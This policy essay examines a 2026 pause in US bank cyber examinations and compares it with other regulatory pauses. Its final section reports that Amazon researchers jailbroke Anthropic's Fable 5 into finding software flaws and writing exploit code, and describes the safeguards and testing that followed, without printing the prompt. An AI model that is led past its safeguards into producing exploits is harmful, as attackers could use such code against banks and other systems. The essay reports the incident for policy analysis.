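The pause is easy to confuse with another decision the US agencies made that spring. On 17 April the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC issued the revised model-risk guidance (SR 26-2 in the Fed's version), which excludes generative and agentic AI. That guidance concerns the models banks themselves use, whereas the paused examinations concerned banks' defences against attack. The exclusion applies to tools such as a bank's own customer-service chatbot, while model-risk guidance has never covered a thief using Mythos to break into the bank.

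Bowman said that supervisors had gradually applied the previous guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-changing technology might need a different approach. The new guidance covers traditional models and basic AI applications. For everything else, she expected banks to rely on "other risk-management and governance practices".

Several general rules apply whatever technology a bank uses. Banks must have an information security programme that protects customer data, and must report serious computer incidents to their regulator within 36 hours. Guidance from 2023 covers the risks of relying on outside suppliers, which matters because many banks buy their AI from other companies. But Bowman called the supplier guidance vague and said the Fed was working to rewrite it.

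IT examinations are another of these general checks, so if the pause covered them at the largest banks, the regulators had suspended part of the oversight meant to cover AI after SR 26-2 excluded it. No public evidence suggests they intended this. It could easily happen by accident, because one team writes guidance on models and another schedules cyber examinations.

Stanley (2026) argued in June, in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, that banks still had to manage the risks of these tools even without definitive guidance. This is correct but incomplete, because when an examiner later criticises a bank's controls, the bank can reply that nobody had told it what adequate controls were.

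### From June to December

Regulators soon began asking about AI anyway. On 12 June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report, again from unnamed sources, that Fed and OCC supervisors were asking about AI in routine examinations. They asked whether an AI system could reach data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's standards. The questions were meant only to help regulators understand how banks used AI. They partly filled the gap left by SR 26-2, but did not replace examinations of banks' defences against outside attackers.

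In July the agencies turned to the risk that attackers could steal examination files, which can list a bank's unrepaired weaknesses. The OCC had already suffered a breach that lasted from May 2023 to February 2025. After the breach became public, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing some information with the OCC electronically, according to media reports cited by S&P Global.

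The three agencies responded to this problem on 16 July. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) lets examiners read the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it onto government systems. The agencies also committed to tell a bank about a serious breach of its confidential data within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the law prevents them. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) pointed out that the regulators' promise is in a memo that nobody can enforce, while the banks' own 36-hour reporting duty is a binding rule.

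Even so, the July procedures reduced one of the dangers of bank examinations while letting the examinations continue, and the agencies kept their access to the information throughout. In May, AFME had proposed a cruder solution, asking the ECB to request mostly aggregate figures. An overseer that receives only aggregates can't check whether a particular flaw has been fixed.

Voluntary reporting might have replaced some of the information lost in the pause, but banks had a reason to hold back. In July, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) described a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its weaknesses to Gold Eagle, a new hub for sharing information about flaws.

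By October supervisors were asking harder questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Fed and two other US regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the heads of the US agencies told a House committee on 1 December that they were being "vigilant" after a breach of a Treasury system.

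There appears to be no public record of the paused examinations resuming. Examiners were asking questions in June and October, but the reports of those questions cover banks' use of AI and don't mention the postponed examinations. The regulators may have restarted them quietly, merged them into other examinations or left them on hold. If the largest banks are on the 12-month cycle, each should have had a new IT assessment by about May 2027. Outsiders may never see the results, because examination findings are confidential. The agencies could still publish how many examinations they postponed and how many they have since completed, without naming any bank.

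### The dispute over examiners' powers

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent on 3 June, two weeks after the news of the pause. In the letter, which the committee published, she accused the administration of leaving banks more vulnerable to AI-enabled attacks. She did not mention the pause but objected to staff cuts and new limits on examiners, most of which began before Mythos existed.

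In October 2025 Bowman announced a 30 per cent cut in the Fed's supervision and regulation staff, intended to reduce layers of management, according to Banking Dive. That month the OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, one of the grounds on which they can take enforcement action against a bank. In February 2026 Warren and four other senators asked them to withdraw the proposal.

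Warren wrote that the proposed definition would let examiners act on a cyber weakness only if it was "likely" to cause material harm to the bank's finances. Possible or plausible harm would no longer be enough. She argued that a flaw nobody has yet exploited is hard to describe as likely to cause such harm.

Examiners' ability to act depends heavily on whether they may consider flaws together. Suppose a bank has 30 unrepaired flaws, each with a 3 per cent chance of causing a serious loss within a year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one causes a serious loss is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. An examiner who had to justify action flaw by flaw could never act against this bank, because no single flaw is likely to cause such a loss.

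The regulators have a serious argument for directing examiners towards material financial risks and away from faults in process and documentation. Bowman contends that supervisors had not properly identified, understood or acted on the risks that contributed to the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other regional banks in March 2023. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a group of senators quote her on this and agree that supervision needed to improve. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, told Congress in June that Washington had too often tried to eliminate risks instead of managing them (OCC, *Comptroller Gould Testifies on Agency Activities*, 2026).

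That remedy suits some risks better than others. An examiner can measure a bank's losses on bonds directly, but cyber weaknesses often first show up as faults in process, such as an incomplete list of the software a bank runs or a patch installed three months late. Buch included accurate software inventories among the basic controls banks need. An examiner who learns to treat such faults as mere paperwork may miss the earliest signs of a serious problem.

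The OCC and the FDIC completed their new rules on 27 August (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). In October Warren urged regulators to scrap the policies that had raised the threshold for criticising banks, warning that these policies could hamper oversight of growing AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

Her objections to the rules apply with or without a pause in examinations, and a short pause could be reasonable even if she is right. But the new limits make a pause riskier. A delay of a few months is acceptable if the supervisor can then send in enough examiners and order quick repairs. After the changes of 2025 and 2026, the Fed has fewer people to work through postponed examinations, and OCC examiners who find an unrepaired flaw need a stronger case before they can make the bank fix it.

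## What happens when examinations stop

No public figures yet show how the 2026 pause affected the banks. But examinations have stopped or become rarer before, and economists have compared the affected banks with similar banks that were examined as usual. The clearest case began in 1983, when a regional supervisor moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas and lost most of its staff.

### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

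Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were US lenders that took deposits and mostly made home mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved in September 1983, only a few months after getting approval for the move, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they split almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, supervisors normally handled no more than three thrifts each.

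Supervisors usually pay most attention to the riskiest banks, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others can make supervision look useless or even harmful. The move avoided this problem because it had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated it as a natural experiment. They compared the about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the affected district with those in the rest of the country, which followed the same rules. They estimated the effect of losing oversight as the difference between how much the two groups changed after the move.

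A draft of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), reports that examinations per thrift fell by 28 per cent. Scrutiny fell by more than that, because examiners who had once stayed for several days now mostly visited for less than a day. It took about two years to return to normal.

During those years the district's thrifts moved into commercial property, land development and construction, which were riskier than home loans. They raised the share of their assets in these investments by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than thrifts elsewhere did, depending on the researchers' controls. By the end of 1985 the gap was more than seven points. They also expanded 15 to 21 per cent more than the others.

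Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly as a share of assets. But the increase came from items such as goodwill, which cannot absorb losses the way real capital can. Excluding those items, their capital ratio fell by about one percentage point relative to other thrifts. The average thrift then reported capital of only about 3.5 per cent of assets. A supervisor who relied on the reported figures would have thought these thrifts were getting safer.

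Falling oil prices and a Texas property boom could have explained some of this, so the researchers checked both. Thrifts in Arkansas took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, although neither state depended much on oil. Leaving out Texas hardly changed the results. Similar commercial banks in the same district had a different supervisor and did not take extra risk.

The recovery in examinations is also good evidence that they limit risk-taking. In early 1986 other districts lent the Dallas office 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The number of examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 figure, and the thrifts stopped adding to their extra risk. The borrowed staff achieved this with no previous knowledge of the thrifts, but the thrifts already held the risky loans they had made over the previous two years.

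Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30 per cent. Outside the district, 26 per cent of thrifts failed, so this adds about five percentage points. They estimate that this led to roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the government's deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This is the least certain number in the study. Five per cent of the district's 170 federally chartered thrifts is only eight or nine, so the estimate seems to extend the effect to all of the nearly 500 thrifts in the district, including state-chartered ones that the comparison left out. Counting only the federally chartered thrifts, at the same average cost, gives about $1.9 billion. Neither figure fully covers the extra losses from insolvent thrifts in the district staying open longer.

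In 1980 and 1982 Congress had given thrifts new powers to make these riskier investments, so the supervisors left just as the thrifts were entering businesses most of their managers did not know. This timing makes the case more relevant to a capability jump than an ordinary staff shortage would be.

### Longer intervals between examinations

Most gaps are much milder than the one in Dallas. The 12-month and 18-month examination cycles date from 1992, and a healthy bank qualifies for the 18-month cycle if its assets are below a threshold, which lawmakers and regulators have raised several times. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared banks just above and just below the threshold from 1994 to 2012. These banks are nearly the same size, so a sudden difference in their results at the threshold probably comes from how often examiners visit. In practice,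 the average time between examinations differed by about 100 days.

| Measure | Average bank | Change when examinations are 100 days closer together |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | About 12% | Up 1.68 percentage points |
| Non-performing loans, as a share of all loans | About 1% | Down 0.64 points |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | About 0.4% | Down 0.09 points |
| Money set aside for loan losses, as a share of all loans | About 0.4% | Down 0.16 points |

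More frequent examination did not significantly change the banks' interest margins, so the higher profits probably came from smaller losses. The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size, because a reduction of 0.64 points is more than half of the average bank's non-performing loans, which is a lot to expect from an examination three months earlier.

The study also covers only banks near the threshold, which never exceeded $500 million in assets in that period. In *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, Emmons (2012) pointed out that an earlier version offered no evidence about large US banks. The banks in the 2026 pause were the largest in the country.

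Regulators have argued that longer intervals between examinations do no harm. *Expanded Examination Cycle for Certain Small Insured Depository Institutions* (Federal Register, 2016) explains why they raised the asset threshold for longer intervals from $500 million to $1 billion. The FDIC had found that, among banks with less than $1 billion in assets, those with one of the two best overall ratings failed within five years one-seventh as often as those with worse ratings. The pattern was much the same for banks above and below $500 million.

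These figures are a good reason to examine highly rated banks less often than troubled ones. But they compare banks with different ratings, not similar banks examined at different intervals. From 1992, examiners had to visit banks of $500 million to $1 billion every year, so the good record of those banks is weak evidence about an 18-month cycle. The agencies also planned to continue off-site monitoring and kept the right to examine any bank sooner. They made a similar case in September 2026, when a new law raised the threshold from $3 billion to $6 billion. The OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026) calls the newly eligible banks low-risk and says off-site monitoring will continue, but does not compare intervals.

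Some research does give reason to doubt that more supervision is always better. Rezende and Wu describe research across many countries that linked stronger official powers over banks to worse banking and more corruption, except where political institutions were very good. Kandrac and Schlusche contrast their own result with earlier US research that found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient regulators were. But the studies these papers cite concern regulators' powers and staffing, not what banks do when examiners stop coming.

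### How quickly an examination goes out of date

The harm from a pause in examinations depends partly on how long the last examination remains useful. Hirtle and Lopez (1999) estimated that the private information examiners collect about a bank stays useful for six to twelve quarters. The San Francisco Fed's *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* treats that range as an upper limit and considers yearly examinations reasonable. The information becomes outdated faster when the banking industry is under stress.

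Cole and Gunther, in *A CAMEL rating's shelf life*, used a harder test, asking whether a bank's examination rating predicted its survival better than a monitoring system that used only public accounting data. Once the rating was more than two quarters old, the public data usually did better. The two results are compatible because an old rating can predict survival less well than fresh accounts and still contain information that the accounts leave out.

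On a 12-month cycle, a bank's rating is at most four quarters old. A three-month pause raises that to five, which is still below the range in which ratings stop being informative. Adding six months to an 18-month cycle makes the oldest rating eight quarters old, well inside that range.

These estimates probably understate the harm of pausing cyber examinations. Public accounts can partly replace an examination of a bank's loans, but banks do not publish quarterly figures on their unpatched software. A capability jump can also make last month's findings out of date, which is a good reason to drop an obsolete procedure but makes current information about the bank more valuable.

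Examiners who work far from a bank probably learn less about it that is not already public. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicted supervisory ratings from public data with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. Examiners' ratings were closer to the model's predictions when the examiners worked off-site or were based more than 50 miles away. The researchers also conclude that supervision produces economically meaningful information beyond what banks disclose.

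A supervisor's distance seems to affect how banks behave too. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage studied banks whose local supervisory office had closed (*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*). Those banks still had a supervisor, but they lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail in the 2008–09 financial crisis. Nearby supervisors had made banks recognise losses earlier and restricted large cash payouts.

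### The pauses of 2020

On 24 March 2020, the Federal Reserve (2020) announced that it would temporarily reduce examinations because of the COVID-19 pandemic and focus on monitoring and staying in touch with banks. It suspended regular examinations of banks with less than $100 billion in assets until at least the last week of April, according to the ABA Banking Journal. It made exceptions for urgent work and for anything critical to a bank's safety or to consumer protection. It also deferred a significant portion of its planned examinations of larger banks, but larger banks that owed it annual capital plans still had to submit them.

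The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes how officials reviewed the examinations planned for large banks and chose which to defer. The pause also freed some of the Fed's own staff, and *Ensuring ‘safety and soundness’ amid COVID-19* (Blanco, 2022) reports that some Boston Fed examiners helped set up emergency lending programmes. The Fed resumed examinations in June, with its staff still working remotely.

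This pause was much better defined than the one in 2026, because the Fed published the scope, the exceptions and a date for review. But the Fed also gave banks 90 more days to fix problems that examiners had already found, according to *Federal Reserve to Limit Supervisory Activities during Pandemic*, a summary by the law firm Lewis Rice. Such an extension would be a mistake after a jump in attackers' abilities. Many of the problems in the Fed's case would have been no more dangerous in June than in March, unlike the security weaknesses that the ECB told banks to fix without delay in 2026.

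It is hard to tell whether the 2020 pause did any damage, because governments were supporting borrowers on a huge scale and the Fed soon limited what large banks could pay their shareholders. Remote examination lasted longer, and we have some evidence about its effects. In *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, a thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, Shin compared banks far from a supervisor's field office with banks nearby. After examinations moved off-site, the distant banks took on riskier assets and prepared less cautiously for losses. This evidence is weaker than the Dallas study because distant banks may have had different customers, whom the pandemic affected differently. But the result fits what happened when supervisory offices closed.

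Supervisors were more positive. The Minneapolis Fed's *Bank examinations during COVID-19* concluded that virtual examinations had worked well. Both accounts could be right, since an examination can run smoothly and still miss what an examiner would have noticed in the building. GAO (2022), which audits US government agencies for Congress, found that the Fed, the FDIC and two other regulators had taken or planned steps to learn from the experience. As of June 2022, the OCC had neither done nor planned such a review. Four years later, the OCC reportedly joined the Fed in pausing cyber examinations.

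The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and most food in the United States, had more trouble replacing its visits. In March 2020 it postponed most inspections of factories at home and abroad, keeping only those it considered critical. It began resuming priority inspections in the United States in July. In the meantime it asked manufacturers for records, reviewed some sites remotely and tested samples of products at the border.

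Each substitute could find some problems and not others. A factory's records are little help if someone skipped a cleaning step but recorded it as done. A video tour shows only what somebody points the camera at. Border tests don't rely on the manufacturer, but they catch only faults present in the sample. If one package in a hundred is contaminated, an inspector who tests 60 at random has a 55 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

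Postponed inspections also leave a backlog. An agency that misses a full year of inspections and then works 25 per cent faster than before needs four years to catch up. When an overseer estimates how much a pause will disrupt its work, it should therefore include the months after the restart, especially if it has lost staff.

### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have treated 2000 as 1900. US bank regulators responded with special examinations of how each bank was fixing the problem. They also set deadlines for each stage of the work and expected banks to finish testing their most important systems by 30 June 1999.

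Regulators postponed other demands to leave time for this work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission held back new rules that would have required major reprogramming between June 1999 and March 2000, so programmers did not have to make unrelated changes to the systems they were repairing and testing.

This was nearly the opposite of the 2026 pause. Regulators examined the dangerous systems more and relieved the specialists of other demands. There were few serious failures in the new year, but that is only weak evidence that the examinations helped, because some countries that prepared much less also had few. The episode is better evidence that supervisors can examine a large repair effort without stopping it.

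Regulators in the 1990s had an easier task. They knew what the flaw was and exactly when it would matter, so they could write procedures and deadlines years ahead. After Mythos, nobody knew how many flaws remained or when attackers would have similar tools.

### Applying this evidence to a planned pause

The Dallas gap was accidental, lasted about two years and affected nearly everything supervisors did. A planned pause can be limited to three months and one type of examination. If the extra risk in Dallas had grown evenly from the move to the end of 1985, three months would have added a little under one percentage point to the share of risky assets, compared with more than seven for the whole period. Banks that expect examiners back on a known date may add even less risk.

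Thrifts also had more to gain from taking extra risk than banks have from leaving their software unpatched. A thrift's owners kept the profit if a risky loan succeeded, while the insurance fund took much of the loss if the thrift failed. A bank that has just watched Mythos find flaws in its own code has good reason to fix them. The temptation to delay is greater with slow and expensive jobs, such as replacing an outdated system, because the bank saves money now and may never suffer an attack. Those jobs are the most likely to be put off if examiners stay away.

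A pause in cyber examinations is more dangerous than the bank studies suggest, for two reasons. Loans usually take months or years to go bad, but an attacker can use a new flaw within days. A large bank is also connected to many others, so an attack on it could do far more damage than the failure of a small thrift. The studies measure neither effect.

### A rule for pausing examinations

An overseer should pause an examination only if it takes time from the people fixing the danger. During the pause, the overseer should keep incident reporting and regular contact between examiners and the bank, name a substitute for the examination, and set a date to restart it.

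An examination should go ahead if the people it needs are not working on the repairs. A supervisor can check this by asking each bank which people the examination would need and for how many days. This limit on what to pause is mostly a matter of judgement. It follows from the argument about specialists' time, which still lacks figures, and it is consistent with the year-2000 work.

The evidence for keeping examiners in contact with banks is stronger. Thrifts took more risk when supervisors stopped visiting, as did banks when their supervisors moved further away. A weekly call is probably less effective than a visit, though none of these studies tested calls. Incident reporting is a sensible minimum, but with it the overseer learns of a weakness only after something has gone wrong.

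A substitute has to include some information that the bank did not prepare. The Dallas thrifts reported higher capital while their real capital was falling, and the FDA's records requests had the same weakness. For cyber defences, an examiner could choose 30 systems at random and check whether the bank had installed the latest patches. If all 30 passed, the examiner could be 95 per cent confident that at least about 90 per cent of the bank's systems were patched. The studies did not test this check, but it would take far less staff time than a full examination.

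A pause in examinations should have a restart date because longer pauses can do disproportionately more harm. In Dallas the extra risk kept growing until examiners returned. If risk grows steadily and expected harm depends on both the size and duration of the risk, a six-month pause does four times the harm of a three-month pause but saves only twice as much staff time. The research doesn't identify a safe length. Three months is a reasonable starting point for banks on a yearly cycle, because it keeps every rating less than six quarters old. If the banks are still overwhelmed when the date arrives, the overseer can extend the pause, but it should have to publish its reasons and set a new date.

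## Stopping the activity until it can be assessed again

Airlines could fly the 787 again after about three months, because engineers could protect the aircraft without fully explaining the fire. Other pauses have been harder to end. Biologists put off some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and the US nuclear regulator stopped licensing new reactors after an accident in 1979. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. The US government stopped paying for certain virus experiments in 2014 and imposed a wider pause in 2025. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models.

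| Activity stopped | What overseers had to learn | Who did the work | Exit condition | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | Whether altered bacteria could spread disease, and how to contain them | Biologists and the main US funder of medical research | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | 7 months |
| New US reactor licences, 1979 | Why operators misread a small leak | The regulator's staff and a presidential commission | A list of new requirements for each stage of operation | 11 months to low power, 17 to full power |
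| 737 MAX flights, 2019 | Why pilots could not recover, and how to fix the aircraft | Boeing, with regulators checking | Approval of a new design and new training | 20 months in the US |
| Federal funding of some virus research, 2014 | Whether the benefits justified the risk of an accident | An advisory board and a contractor | A new funding policy | 38 months |
| Federal funding of a wider range of research, 2025 | Which experiments were too dangerous to fund | The White House science office | A new policy | 40 projects still on hold in September 2026 |
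| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | How serious a gap in the safeguards was | Anthropic, Amazon and government testers | None published | 19 days |

### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources, and they usually copy it inside bacteria. By 1973 the method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. Nobody had a test for whether an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease, and the usual host, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut.

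In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Most other work could continue. The pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg's group asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called an international meeting for early the next year.

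About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They still couldn't say how dangerous recombinant DNA experiments were, so they worked on containment. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, developed a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 that still prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

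Evidence about the hazards came only after recombinant DNA research had restarted. In the late 1970s NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules several times from 1979 onwards. The moratorium had given biologists time to agree on how to study the hazards safely.

### Reactor licences after Three Mile Island

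US nuclear safety analyses in the 1970s concentrated on large pipe breaks. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began with a much smaller fault, when a valve stuck open and cooling water slowly drained away. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

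The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences but let most of the roughly 70 existing reactors keep running. This kept the total risk from growing but did little to reduce the existing risk. The NRC's choice was defensible, because closing every reactor would have removed a large part of the country's electricity supply, but the existing plants still needed changes.

An NRC task force produced a first list of improvements by July. In October a presidential commission led by John Kemeny criticised the operators' training, the control room and the NRC itself. The NRC then sorted its new requirements by stage, so that plant owners could see which they had to meet before loading fuel and which could wait until full power.

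In February 1980 the NRC let the first new reactor, Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee, load fuel and run at up to 5 per cent of its power. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, roughly in proportion to the power at which the reactor has been running, so operators who made a mistake at 5 per cent would have about a twentieth as much heat to remove as at full power. Sequoyah's operators practised cooling the core without pumps during this period, a skill that had mattered at Three Mile Island. The NRC issued its first full-power licence since the accident in August, to North Anna 2 in Virginia.

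A low-power licence is a good model for a partial restart because it reduced the possible harm and let the operators learn something they needed to know. If an overseer instead let 5 per cent of the reactors run at full power, it would reduce the number of possible accidents but not how bad each one could be.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

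Boeing judged this hazard acceptable because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and start to correct it within about four seconds. The assumption came from longstanding certification practice. In Boeing's simulator tests, pilots faced the nose-down movement without the failed sensor that would cause it in service. As the NTSB pointed out in September 2019, this meant the tests left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The crews in the two crashes had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several warnings at once. A congressional inquiry later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

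The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. The FAA left the aircraft flying and reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved. Its own analysis predicted that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or roughly one every three years. The second crash came 132 days after the first, in Ethiopia, and killed 157 people. At the predicted rate, the chance of another crash that soon was about 11 per cent, and it should have been lower while the fleet was small. The reminder, a temporary measure, had relied on the same assumption about pilots as the original assessment.

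China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe followed, and the FAA acted on 13 March 2019. Boeing repeatedly predicted a return within months, but the FAA refused to set a date. In June 2019 FAA pilots found in a simulator that a computer fault could also push the nose down, and later reviews raised concerns about wiring. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once each time they showed the nose too high, and never push harder than a pilot could counter. Pilots from several countries tried the new procedures, and the FAA required simulator training before it lifted the grounding in November 2020. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

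In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond. This was as important as the repair, because other aircraft had passed assessments based on the same assumptions.

### Virus research in 2014 and 2025

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and it is disputed mainly when it makes a virus deadlier or easier to spread. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets through the air. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted a year.

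After accidents with anthrax and flu samples at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding in October 2014 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. A federal advisory board led a review of this research, and the NIH hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to analyse the risks and benefits. Few data existed on how often laboratory workers make mistakes or become infected. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2023 that the policy did not specify clearly enough which research needed this review.

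President Trump ordered a broader pause in May 2025, to last at least until the White House science office had written a new policy. The order gave the office 120 days, until early September 2025, but the policy did not appear until the summer of 2026. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the new policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including attempts to revive extinct pathogens. An independent board replaces the funding agencies' own review of other research that may be dangerous.

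The 40 projects that the government halted in 2025 are still on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others involve antibodies. Agencies had another 120 days, until roughly the end of November, to issue detailed guidance. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said in the article that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also notes that some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to understand. So even with the new policy, scientists whose projects are on hold can't tell what would allow their work to restart.

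### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

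Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. That evening the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

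Export controls were an awkward tool for this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, said this was the first time they had been used to control access to an AI model. He thought the department had probably relied on a rule that lets it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, pointed out that export controls were designed for things that cross borders, but the model stays on US servers and only access to it crosses a border. Rozenshtein also warned that controls on foreign nationals might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

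The order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported Lutnick's warning that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. But he did not explain why the restriction had become necessary three days after the release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who suggested to Axios that the model would stay locked down until the government had "hardened" its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

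The models returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong users. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 still went only to US organisations with government approval.

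Most of what is known about the testing comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also asked eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the exploit, and all eight could. Testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI's judgement included the old safeguards, its tests support ending the withdrawal but give equal reason to doubt that it was needed.

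Lutnick based the restoration on Anthropic's promises as well as tests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that his letter, seen by Reuters, listed the company's agreement to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't keep these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic says it will also give the government earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

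Officials seem to have had at least two worries, and the classifier addressed only one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government also worried that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China. A list of approved users can reduce that danger, but a better filter on Fable 5 can't.

The government appears not to have published CAISI's results, the department's evaluation of diversion risks, or any standard that Fable 5 had to meet. Nor has anyone shown that the government had hardened its systems by 30 June. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, and asked for its work to be published where possible (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing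 System* reports that the government finished a framework for reviewing new models in early August but kept it private. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Other developers could not tell from this episode what their own models would have to pass.

### When the argument for pausing holds

The case for pausing the activity assumes that the harm would be irreversible, that the overseer can soon get the knowledge it lacks, and that the pause can bind everyone who might cause the harm.

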